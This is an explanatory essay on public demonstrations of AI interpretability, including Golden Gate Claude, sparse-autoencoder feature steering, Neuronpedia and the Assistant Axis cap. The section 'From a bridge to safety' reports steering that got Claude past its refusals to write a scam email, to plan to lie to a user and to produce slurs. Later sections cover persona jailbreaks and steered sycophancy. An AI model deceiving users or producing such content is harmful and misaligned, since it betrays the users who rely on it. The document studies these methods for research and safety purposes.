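# Public demonstrations of AI interpretability, from Golden Gate Claude to interactive circuit explorers, and what people learned from them

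## What do these demonstrations show, and what would count as understanding it?

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained AI model to find out how it produces its answers. Since 2024, AI companies and independent developers have demonstrated some of this work to the public. People have chatted with a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. They have also searched catalogues of concepts that researchers found inside models, and followed diagrams of the steps behind a single answer. Most of these demonstrations depend on translating some of the model's arithmetic into concepts that people can name.

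### From text to activations

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps for the usual design, the transformer. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists in two stages. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" can come out differently after "river" than after "savings". A feedforward block then transforms each list on its own. Both work by addition:

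new list = old list + attention output + feedforward output

The list is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes. Anyone who has the model can record all of them and change them while the model runs, but they are hard to interpret. When Anthropic announced its findings on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, it described a model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning.

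An obvious approach is to study a network's units, meaning its individual neurons or channels, one at a time. If a unit were active only for text about dogs, a researcher could label it "dogs". This sometimes works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that found neurons tracking quotation marks and brackets. But it often fails because a single unit can be active for several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). A neuron in a classic image network is active for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

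The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts share. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours and only two numbers to represent them. No colour can have a unit to itself, but each can have its own direction. One way to arrange them is a third of a turn apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

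The first unit is −0.5 for both green and blue, so telling them apart requires the second unit too. Sharing units this way causes interference. When red and green are both present, they add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is the same length as either arrow alone and looks just like a negative amount of blue. Sharing therefore works best when few concepts are present at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks could represent more concepts than they had dimensions, and that they represented more as each concept appeared more rarely. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because units with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have more than enough dimensions for their concepts.

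### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present. The red arrow above would be one. Researchers also use the word for things such as single neurons and the nodes of a circuit diagram. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this ambiguity to a disagreement about the right level at which to study a network.

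The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder measures how strongly each feature is present and sets negative readings to zero, which leaves a list of mostly zeros called the sparse code. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The reconstruction error is the difference between this sum and the original activations.

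If the model's activation in the earlier colour example is (2.1, 0.3), the encoder measures how far this points along each arrow by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. It gets 2.1 for red, −0.79 for green and −1.31 for blue. It then sets the negatives to zero, which gives the sparse code (2.1, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2.1 × red, or (2.1, 0). The missing part is (0, 0.3), whose squared length is 0.09, compared with 4.5 for the original activation. So "red, at strength 2.1" accounts for 98% of the activation by this measure. The other 2% could be noise or something for which the dictionary has no entry.

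In practice nobody supplies the arrows. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over a great many activations to make this sum small:

squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. At λ = 0.1, the loss for the example above is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. A higher λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Training doesn't label the directions it finds, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts where each one is active and write a label.

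Researchers can also edit the code. They can raise red from 2.1 to 5 and let the model continue from the altered activation, which is a form of steering. Adding only this change to the original activation gives (5, 0.3). Replacing the activation with the decoder's whole output would give (5, 0), which also deletes the leftover part. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect of the edit then gets mixed up with the damage from the deletion.

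The real dictionaries are very large but still leave a lot out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained in that one layer. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Anthropic also said that the features it found were a small subset of the concepts in the model, and that finding the full set with its methods would take far more computing than training the model had.

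It is hard to say whether 65% is good, because explained variance is a poor guide to whether the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran autoencoders on data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In a second setting, where some features were more common than others, the best design recovered 43% of the true features, and those it missed were mostly the rarer ones.

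This doesn't make the features in Claude spurious. Templeton and colleagues had separate evidence for some of them from checking whether the concept was in the text when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature changed the output to match. But they acknowledged choosing those features for their straightforward interpretations. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, argue for keeping four claims separate. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The claims are that an autoencoder recovers the true structure, that a label predicts when a feature is active, that an explanation matches what the model actually computes (faithfulness), and that a feature is useful for some task.

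### What a visitor can do

The public material sorts most naturally by what it lets a visitor do.

Talking to an altered model takes the least preparation. Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, was an ordinary chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors could choose what to ask but not which feature to change.

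Visitors can also browse features. The best-known place to do this is Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other directions from dozens of models. Each feature has a page, called a dashboard, that shows its label, the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. Visitors can immediately test a guess about a feature by typing in a new sentence and seeing whether the feature is active on it.

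Tracing a computation means following an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features influenced which other features and the output for one prompt. Neuronpedia also hosts Circuit Tracer, a tool that draws these graphs for prompts that visitors write.

Finally, people can read or watch an explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes, with illustrations, experiments on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, rhymes and answers in several languages. Readers can't try cases other than those Anthropic selected. The post states that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

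These categories overlap a little. Neuronpedia also offers steering, for example, so a visitor there can alter a model as well as browse it.

### Three tests of understanding

Someone who understands a model, or part of one, should be able to predict what it will do on a new input. Researchers call this simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes forward simulation, where a person predicts the output for a new input, from counterfactual simulation, where a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. For a demonstration, a person might predict the behavior of the whole model, such as how Golden Gate Claude will answer a request for a cake recipe, or of one unit or feature, such as whether the bridge feature will be active on a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge. Near misses like the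 Brooklyn Bridge matter because almost any label fits the examples that someone used to write it.

A fair test also needs a baseline, since people can often predict a model fairly well without an explanation. Hase and Bansal had students study a model's decisions on film reviews or income records and predict new ones, then study the same examples with explanations and predict again. Before seeing explanations, the students were right between 63% and 71% of the time. Only two of the five explanation methods produced clear gains. LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input counted, added about 11 points on the income data. A method that explains a decision by pointing to a similar past case added about 10 points in counterfactual tests. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they were not a lay audience, and none of the methods used features from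 inside a language model. The results therefore don't carry over to the public demonstrations, though the same before-and-after design could be used to test them.

People can predict a model's behavior without understanding how it works. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that simulatability measures how useful an explanation is to a person, not how faithful it is. A visitor could predict Golden Gate Claude very well after noticing that it always brings up the bridge, without knowing that activations exist.

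One test of understanding is whether a reader can predict what will happen if someone changes the model's insides in a particular way. In one example from Anthropic's post, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and its features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A reader who has grasped the intermediate step could predict that, but one who thinks the model memorised the answer would have no reason to. The post's example about rhyme is harder. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers injected the concept "green" at that point, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. A reader who had learned only that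 Claude plans its rhymes might well have guessed wrong.

A person can correctly predict what an edit will do and still know little about how the unedited model reaches its answer. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, for example, an edit changed a model's answer through a normally dormant pathway.

The remaining test is calibration, or whether a visitor's confidence matches their accuracy. A visitor who feels 90% sure of each of ten predictions should get about nine right. If only five are right, the demonstration has left the visitor overconfident, even if they learned other things from it.

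Psychological research gives good reason to suspect this error but doesn't establish it, because none of this research looked at AI demonstrations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. People lowered their ratings after trying. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this happens partly because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A visitor might make the same mistake with a steering slider. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and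 the Illusion of Understanding*, learners also seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding just after someone has explained something to them.

### Enjoyment, the feeling of understanding, and trust

People can enjoy a demonstration, feel that they understand it, or think better of the company behind it, and still fail all three tests. Hase and Bansal also asked their students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. Students rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Visitors saying in a survey that a demonstration was illuminating is therefore weak evidence that they learned how the model works.

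Trust should also be considered separately, and trust in a company is different from trust in its model. Anthropic said it released Golden Gate Claude to let people see the impact of its interpretability work. Its information sheet for businesses, *Unlocking AI understanding*, later presented the model as pointing to a future in which users have much more control over AI. A visitor could accept all of that and still be unable to predict what turning up a different feature would do.

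UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* describes playing with Golden Gate Claude, then having another Claude model diagnose its replies as those of a patient with dementia. The writer evidently had fun and understood the basic method, since the post correctly explains clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value. The post also warns against relying blindly on models that big companies design with their own interests in mind. A neuroscience and AI lab is not a typical audience, though.

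## How did Golden Gate Claude work, and what did it prove?

Templeton and colleagues published their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. Anthropic had already used its method to find features in a very small language model, and the paper showed that the method also worked on a model the company offered to the public. Later that week Anthropic put an altered version of the model on claude.ai, its chat site, where visitors could open it by clicking a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

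Anthropic wanted people to see the impact of its interpretability work. It said that being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It warned visitors that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

In the announcement's examples, Golden Gate Claude recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. It usually said it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like. Willison tried it himself and described the results in *Golden Gate Claude*, a blog post from the day of the demo. Its first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it ended up telling him to pour the chocolate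 over a "bridge/brick combination" that would stay open to pedestrians.

### Finding the bridge feature

The bridge feature came from the largest of the three dictionaries Anthropic trained, which had about 34 million entries. That was too many to read through, so the researchers mostly searched by typing a short prompt on a topic and looking at which features were most active. The feature they later used for the demo was the most active one on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge".

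Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the obvious label was right. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text fitted the label in roughly 1,000 cases where the feature was active. The text was almost always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but sometimes about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or other monuments when it was weakly active. The researchers also tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and this feature was the most active on average in every language they show. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

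The evidence so far shows only when the feature is active. A feature could be active at every mention of the bridge and still have no effect on what Claude writes, so the researchers had to change how active it was to test for an effect.

### The edit, step by step

The edit happens in the middle layer, where Anthropic had trained the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues don't give the layer's number, and they keep the size of the model secret. For every token, in the visitor's question as well as in the reply, the procedure is:

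1. Run the encoder on the middle-layer activation to get the strength of each feature.
2. Run the decoder on those strengths, and subtract the result from the original activation to get the reconstruction error.
3. Replace the bridge feature's strength with a fixed high value, and leave the other strengths alone.
4. Run the decoder on the edited strengths.
5. Add the reconstruction error back.
6. Pass the result to the next layer, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

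The decoder only multiplies and adds, so most of this cancels out. The other features contribute the same amount before and after the edit, and so does the error. This leaves

new activation = old activation + (fixed value − current value) × bridge direction

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has two features, cooking = (1, 0, 0) and bridge = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Claude is reading a request for a pretzel recipe, and the activation is (3, 0.4, 0.2). The encoder measures 3 for cooking and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the bridge. Real encoders also add a learned constant to each measurement. If the constant is 0 for cooking and −0.5 for the bridge, the totals are 3 and −0.1. The encoder sets the negative total to zero, so the strengths are 3 and 0. The decoder then returns (3, 0, 0), and the error is (0, 0.4, 0.2).

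Suppose the bridge feature's highest strength on the sample text was 2, and the researchers fix it at ten times that, or 20. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 20 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 12, 16). Adding back the error gives (3, 12.4, 16.2). The shortcut formula gives the same answer: (3, 0.4, 0.2) + 20 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 12.4, 16.2). The cooking part is still exactly 3, but the activation's length has grown from about 3 to about 20.6, so cooking is now a small part of it.

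The edit looks simpler as a formula than as six steps. On most text the bridge feature is at zero, so clamping it to 20 adds the same vector, 20 times the feature's direction, at every token. If a token already mentions the bridge and the feature is at 1.5, the edit adds 18.5 times the direction. The autoencoder supplies the direction, the feature's current value and a sense of scale. The edit doesn't involve the other 34 million or so features, and it leaves unchanged whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

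In their own experiment, Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation in ordinary text, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength for the public version, which may have been different. The researchers usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They typically had to go beyond the values seen in ordinary text to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because related features normally become active together, whereas they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

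Feedback probably contributes as well. Claude rereads its reply as it writes, so mentioning the bridge once makes it more likely to continue on the subject.

### Is this different from a prompt, role-play or fine-tuning?

Anthropic contrasted the demo with three more familiar ways to get a chatbot to talk about a bridge: asking it to play-act, using a system prompt (text that the operator adds to every conversation), and fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The company called its own method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

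Clamping differs from a system prompt, which adds tokens and can influence the reply only through the model's attention blocks. Clamping adds no tokens, so the conversation contains nothing about bridges until the visitor or Claude brings them up.

But a prompt also works by changing activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes by taking replies a model had written under an instruction, running them through the model again without the instruction, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When they told Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They saw the same pattern with other instructions and other models. Clamping a feature is much cruder because it pushes nearly every token equally hard, including those where even a writer who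 loves bridges would have no reason to think about them.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, go further and prove that, almost surely, no prompt can reproduce the activations of a steered model. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts could in principle be listed one by one, and each produces one particular activation at a given point in the model. Those activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. It also covers a vector chosen to force a match at one token, in which case the activations almost surely differ at the next. The proof doesn't cover clamping a sparse autoencoder's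 feature, though the same reasoning suggests that an exact match would be just as unlikely.

This supports Anthropic's contrast less strongly than it seems to. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier result that any two different prompts also almost surely produce different activations. By that standard, telling Claude to love the bridge and telling it to adore the bridge are distinct too. The theorem is about whether activations are exactly equal, and very different activations can lead to the same words. It does give a reason not to assume that if steering makes a model misbehave, some prompt would too.

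One difference between clamping and fine-tuning is where the change is stored. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while clamping leaves them alone and can be switched off at any moment. This difference is less important than it seems, because adding a fixed vector after a layer gives the same result as adding a constant to that layer's output, and an engineer could save that constant as extra weights. Heyman and Vandeputte cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects of prompting, steering and lightweight fine-tuning can all be written as simple changes to the weights.

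A better reason to distinguish steering from fine-tuning is how much the people making the change know about it. In fine-tuning, a training procedure picks the changes, and afterwards nobody can say what each one means. Anthropic's researchers picked a single direction that they had already labeled, and they had evidence for the label before they changed anything. This is an advantage, and it is what Anthropic meant when it described fine-tuning as making a new black box.

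Role-play is harder to rule out. Nobody asked Claude to pretend, but the layers after the edited middle layer were unchanged and were processing an unusual input. They might have handled "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" much as they handle a character in a story. The replies don't show whether they did, so people who say Golden Gate Claude "believed" it was the bridge are going beyond the evidence.

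### How surgical was it?

The edit was precise in the sense that it changed the strength of one feature out of millions and left the rest of the activation as it was. The word "surgical" also suggests that the edit did no harm elsewhere, and that claim is weaker.

One problem is that feature directions overlap, so a hard push along the bridge direction is also a smaller push along similar directions. Suppose that in the example above, a later layer uses the second of the three numbers to detect San Francisco. The edit raises that number from 0.4 to 12.4, although nobody touched a San Francisco feature. Something like this probably happens in Claude. Templeton and colleagues compared the directions of different features and found that those closest to the bridge feature's included the directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. Anthropic's companion post adds the 1906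 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* to the list.

The replies also show damage that has little to do with San Francisco. After the edit, the model could still write English well, but it was worse at staying on topic and getting things right. Its pretzel recipe, for example, is unusable. The dementia diagnosis that UCSF NeuroAI Lab got from another Claude model listed symptoms including made-up facts, returning to the bridge after the subject had changed, and related but incorrect words, with grammar and fluency intact. The diagnosis is a useful description of the replies, though it shouldn't be taken seriously as a diagnosis.

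### What the replies are evidence of

The experiment did establish that the feature has a causal effect. The researchers had labeled the feature by looking at texts where it was active. They then forced it on in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, and Claude talked about the bridge, as the label predicted. This is a good test because a feature that was only correlated with mentions of the bridge could have had no effect or produced gibberish.

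Anthropic concluded that features are likely to be "a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. It is reasonable to conclude that the bridge feature is part of how Claude represents the bridge. The claim about use needs more evidence, because forcing a feature to ten times its maximum shows what it can do under extreme conditions, not how much Claude normally relies on it.

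To find that out, researchers can do the opposite and set a feature to zero, which they call ablation. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened the answer "Sacramento" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Activity alone wouldn't have made this obvious, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and say that for some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

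There is also the question of whether the bridge feature is Claude's whole concept of the bridge. It almost certainly isn't. On the word "Bridge" in the bridge's name, the next four most active features were for:

- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

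The size of the dictionary also affects how a concept is divided into features. The smallest dictionary, with about a million entries, had a single San Francisco feature. The four-million-entry dictionary had two in its place, and the largest had eleven. It is unclear which of these divisions, if any, Claude itself uses. A concept can also be present without a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

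The bridge was also a favourable case because people write about it a lot, and whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features, while their largest had about 12 million.

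Other features did steer Claude in recognisable ways, though at quite different strengths. Templeton and colleagues give these examples, among others:

| Feature | Strength (times its maximum) | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have |
| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for code that was correct |
| Errors in code | −5 | Ignored a real bug and gave the answer the code should have produced |
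| Addition | 5 | Said that code multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" the phrase "stop and smell the roses" |
| AI assistant | −2 | Said that it was a person |

The researchers selected these successes, so we can't infer from them how often steering works. The paper's closest thing to a fair sample is a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were easier to interpret on average, but that experiment tested labels, not steering.

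It is also unclear how much better dictionary features are than simpler ways of steering. A simpler method takes the activations on a few examples of a concept, subtracts the activations on a few counterexamples, and adds the difference to the model. Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts where steering with a feature had worked. It did about as well on two and failed on five. But they chose the concepts because the features had succeeded, they had only one or two examples of each, and they say the simpler method might match theirs with more data. Conmy and Nanda had already steered GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, with dictionary features in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, with good results for anger and mixed results for weddings. Later comparisons on other models give a better idea of how reliable feature steering is.

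### From a bridge to safety

The announcement ended by saying that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime and deception. The paper gives examples of this. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. When the researchers set a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote an email asking for $1,000,000. With a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum, it planned to lie to the user. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which the researchers found unnerving.

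But in all three of these, the edit made Claude worse. Breaking a safeguard once is much easier than making a model dependably honest, which would require showing that a feature catches most cases of deception, that changing it prevents them, and that the model stays useful afterwards. The researchers had trouble even with the first requirement. They could measure how often the text matched a feature's label when the feature was active, but they had no rigorous way to measure how often the feature was active when the text matched the label. A deception feature could therefore look perfect on the first measure while missing half of all lies.

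Templeton and colleagues report one case in which steering made Claude more honest. They asked it to forget a word, which a model of this kind can't do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, Claude claimed that it had. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also worked. This is encouraging, but it is only one prompt, and it isn't obvious in advance that a feature for internal conflict is the one to raise. They write that their work does not show that any features are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

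A visitor to claude.ai would not have seen any of this. The demo worked even though the model also got things wrong, because its obsession with the bridge was easy to notice and did no harm if it was imperfect. But a safety feature that turned a tenth of all recipes into nonsense would be useless.

### Could a visitor have told?

If Anthropic had instead given the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet a hidden instruction to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer and to claim to be it, that model could have written all three replies in the announcement. The toll, the lovesick car and the self-portrait are ideas a competent writer would come up with if asked.

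A visitor might have looked for other clues by asking the chatbot for its instructions or telling it to stop mentioning the bridge. A prompted model might reveal its instructions or agree to stop, whereas a clamped model has no instructions to reveal, and the clamp stays on whatever the visitor types. But the operator could tell a prompted model to keep its instructions secret and to keep mentioning the bridge even when asked to stop.

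The mistakes are better evidence of clamping, because a model that was only role-playing a love of the bridge would have no particular reason to confuse coating pretzels with coating bricks. The same is true of the hatred experiment, where Claude kept attacking what it had just written. A visitor who knew how the edit worked might well have expected such mistakes, since it affected every token regardless of context. But a visitor without that knowledge would have had little reason to see a garbled recipe as a sign of clamping, because chatbots in 2024 made mistakes anyway and a prompt could also ask for these.

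The examples in the paper don't help much here because they compare the clamped model with the ordinary one, and the useful comparison would be with a prompted one. Researchers could show people a few labelled conversations with the clamped and prompted models, then test whether they can sort unlabelled ones better than chance. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with prompting on three open models, but they looked at activations. They tried working backwards from steered activations to a prompt, and filling the prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. Neither method reproduced the activations, which leaves open whether a person reading the replies would have noticed any difference.

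Visitors had to trust Anthropic's account of how the model worked. They had good reason to, since the company had published the procedure and a good deal of evidence about the feature. But that evidence was in a long technical paper, and chatting with Golden Gate Claude gave people almost no way to check the account.

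## Does steering work as well when other people try it?

Anthropic chose which feature to steer in Golden Gate Claude and how strongly. Since then, public tools have let people pick their own features, and researchers have tested steering on hundreds of concepts. Some features change a model's replies much as their labels suggest, but many don't, and asking for the same thing in a prompt usually works better.

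### Tools for steering a model yourself

The closest successor to Golden Gate Claude is a page on Neuronpedia. A visitor picks an open model, searches for a feature by its label, sets the strength with a slider and sends a message. The page then shows replies from the ordinary model and the steered model side by side, so the visitor can see what steering changed. But to compare steering with a prompt, the visitor has to type that prompt in separately.

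*Steering*, Neuronpedia's guide to the page, describes three methods. The default multiplies the feature's direction by the chosen strength and adds the result to the activations, regardless of how active the feature already is. Anthropic instead clamped the bridge feature to one value. The second method multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along the direction. The third, used in the Assistant Axis demo described below, limits how far the activation can go along the direction.

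Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered steering as a product. In its November 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire argued that prompts often force a binary choice, while a developer can turn up a feature for conciseness by degrees. That is not a strong argument on its own, since a prompt can also ask for two sentences or ten. The company's preview included "Conscious Llama", which used several features to make a model discuss consciousness in depth, something the unsteered model didn't do. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the demo and the accompanying programming interface. It gave no reason, so the deprecation isn't evidence about how well they worked.

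In Goodfire's other public tool, Paint With Ember (2025), a visitor paints a concept such as a dog onto a canvas, and the image model SDXL-Turbo puts a dog there. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that one layer of the model divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each with its own activation. Painting sets the strength of the concept in the patches under the brush. Some results are impressive. When the developers painted a feature for "hands on face in distress" onto a monkey, the model drew the monkey with its own paws on its face rather than human hands.

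A "concept" in this app is usually a group of features that occur together, because Goodfire's autoencoder had 10,240 features and hundreds could be active in one image. The developers found no single feature for a whole cat's head, only features for things like cat eyes and the fur around a cat's face. Painting with a blend of these produced a cat's head, but painting with only the strongest didn't. The developers also restricted text prompts to style, because prompts and painted concepts interacted in unintuitive ways. These decisions make the app easier to use, but they also hide how unreliable single features can be.

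### Keeping a model in character

On 28 January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a demo that Neuronpedia built with Anthropic, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Visitors compare an ordinary version of Llama 70B, an open model, with one that the developers steer to stay close to its usual assistant character. They can read prepared conversations or write their own. The announcement describes the steered version as "not unbreakable" and invites visitors to try to break it. Unlike Golden Gate Claude's steering, which was meant to be obvious, this steering should make no difference until the model starts to drift from that character.

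*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the research behind the demo. The researchers averaged a model's activations while it answered normally, averaged them again while it played other characters, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gives a direction that points towards the assistant, without using a sparse autoencoder. They also had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models they tested stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

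Drift makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In one experiment, the further a role had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often the model then answered harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

The "cap" in the demo is a minimum on how far the activation points towards the assistant. The program measures this at each token and raises it to a threshold if it is too low. With a threshold of 10, a reading of 7 becomes 10 and a reading of 12 stays the same. The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical value and applied it to several neighbouring layers at once. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The cap cut harmful responses by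 nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is much better evidence that steering can be useful than an amusing conversation with a steered model, but the cap isn't a complete defence. Without it, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

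The researchers calibrated the direction and threshold in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the original study. The direction carried over to some extent. Its similarity to the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The English threshold did not carry over, because the model's ordinary state was already below it in each of the 30 other languages. The cap would therefore alter the model even when nothing had gone wrong. This doesn't show that the replies would be worse, but people who saw the cap leave a normal English conversation unchanged can't assume it would do the same in Swahili.

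### A usable range, with side effects

In an early check on its own bridge example, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet (*Evaluating feature steering*, October 2024). The researchers varied each feature's strength from −20 to 20 and had the model answer multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on general knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. If the scale is the same as in the bridge experiment, the tenfold setting that made Claude identify as the bridge is well outside the usable range, which would fit with Golden Gate Claude's frequent mistakes.

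Within the range, several features did what their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideology reduced it by 47%. But there were also side effects that nobody would have guessed from the labels:

- A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%.
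- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

Someone who turned up "gender bias awareness" to make the model fairer would therefore have made it score worse. The labels were based on the texts where each feature was active, and Anthropic concluded that they have no inherent reason to match the feature's effect on the output. The best result came from a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance", which at a strength of 5 reduced age bias by 17% and overall bias by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

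These results cover only 29 features out of millions, on an old model. Defining the usable range by accuracy alone is also a problem, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out. A model may keep its accuracy at a given strength simply because the feature has little effect. That can't be true of the anti-abortion feature, which had large effects inside the range, but it might well be true of the immigration feature.

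### Steering compared with asking

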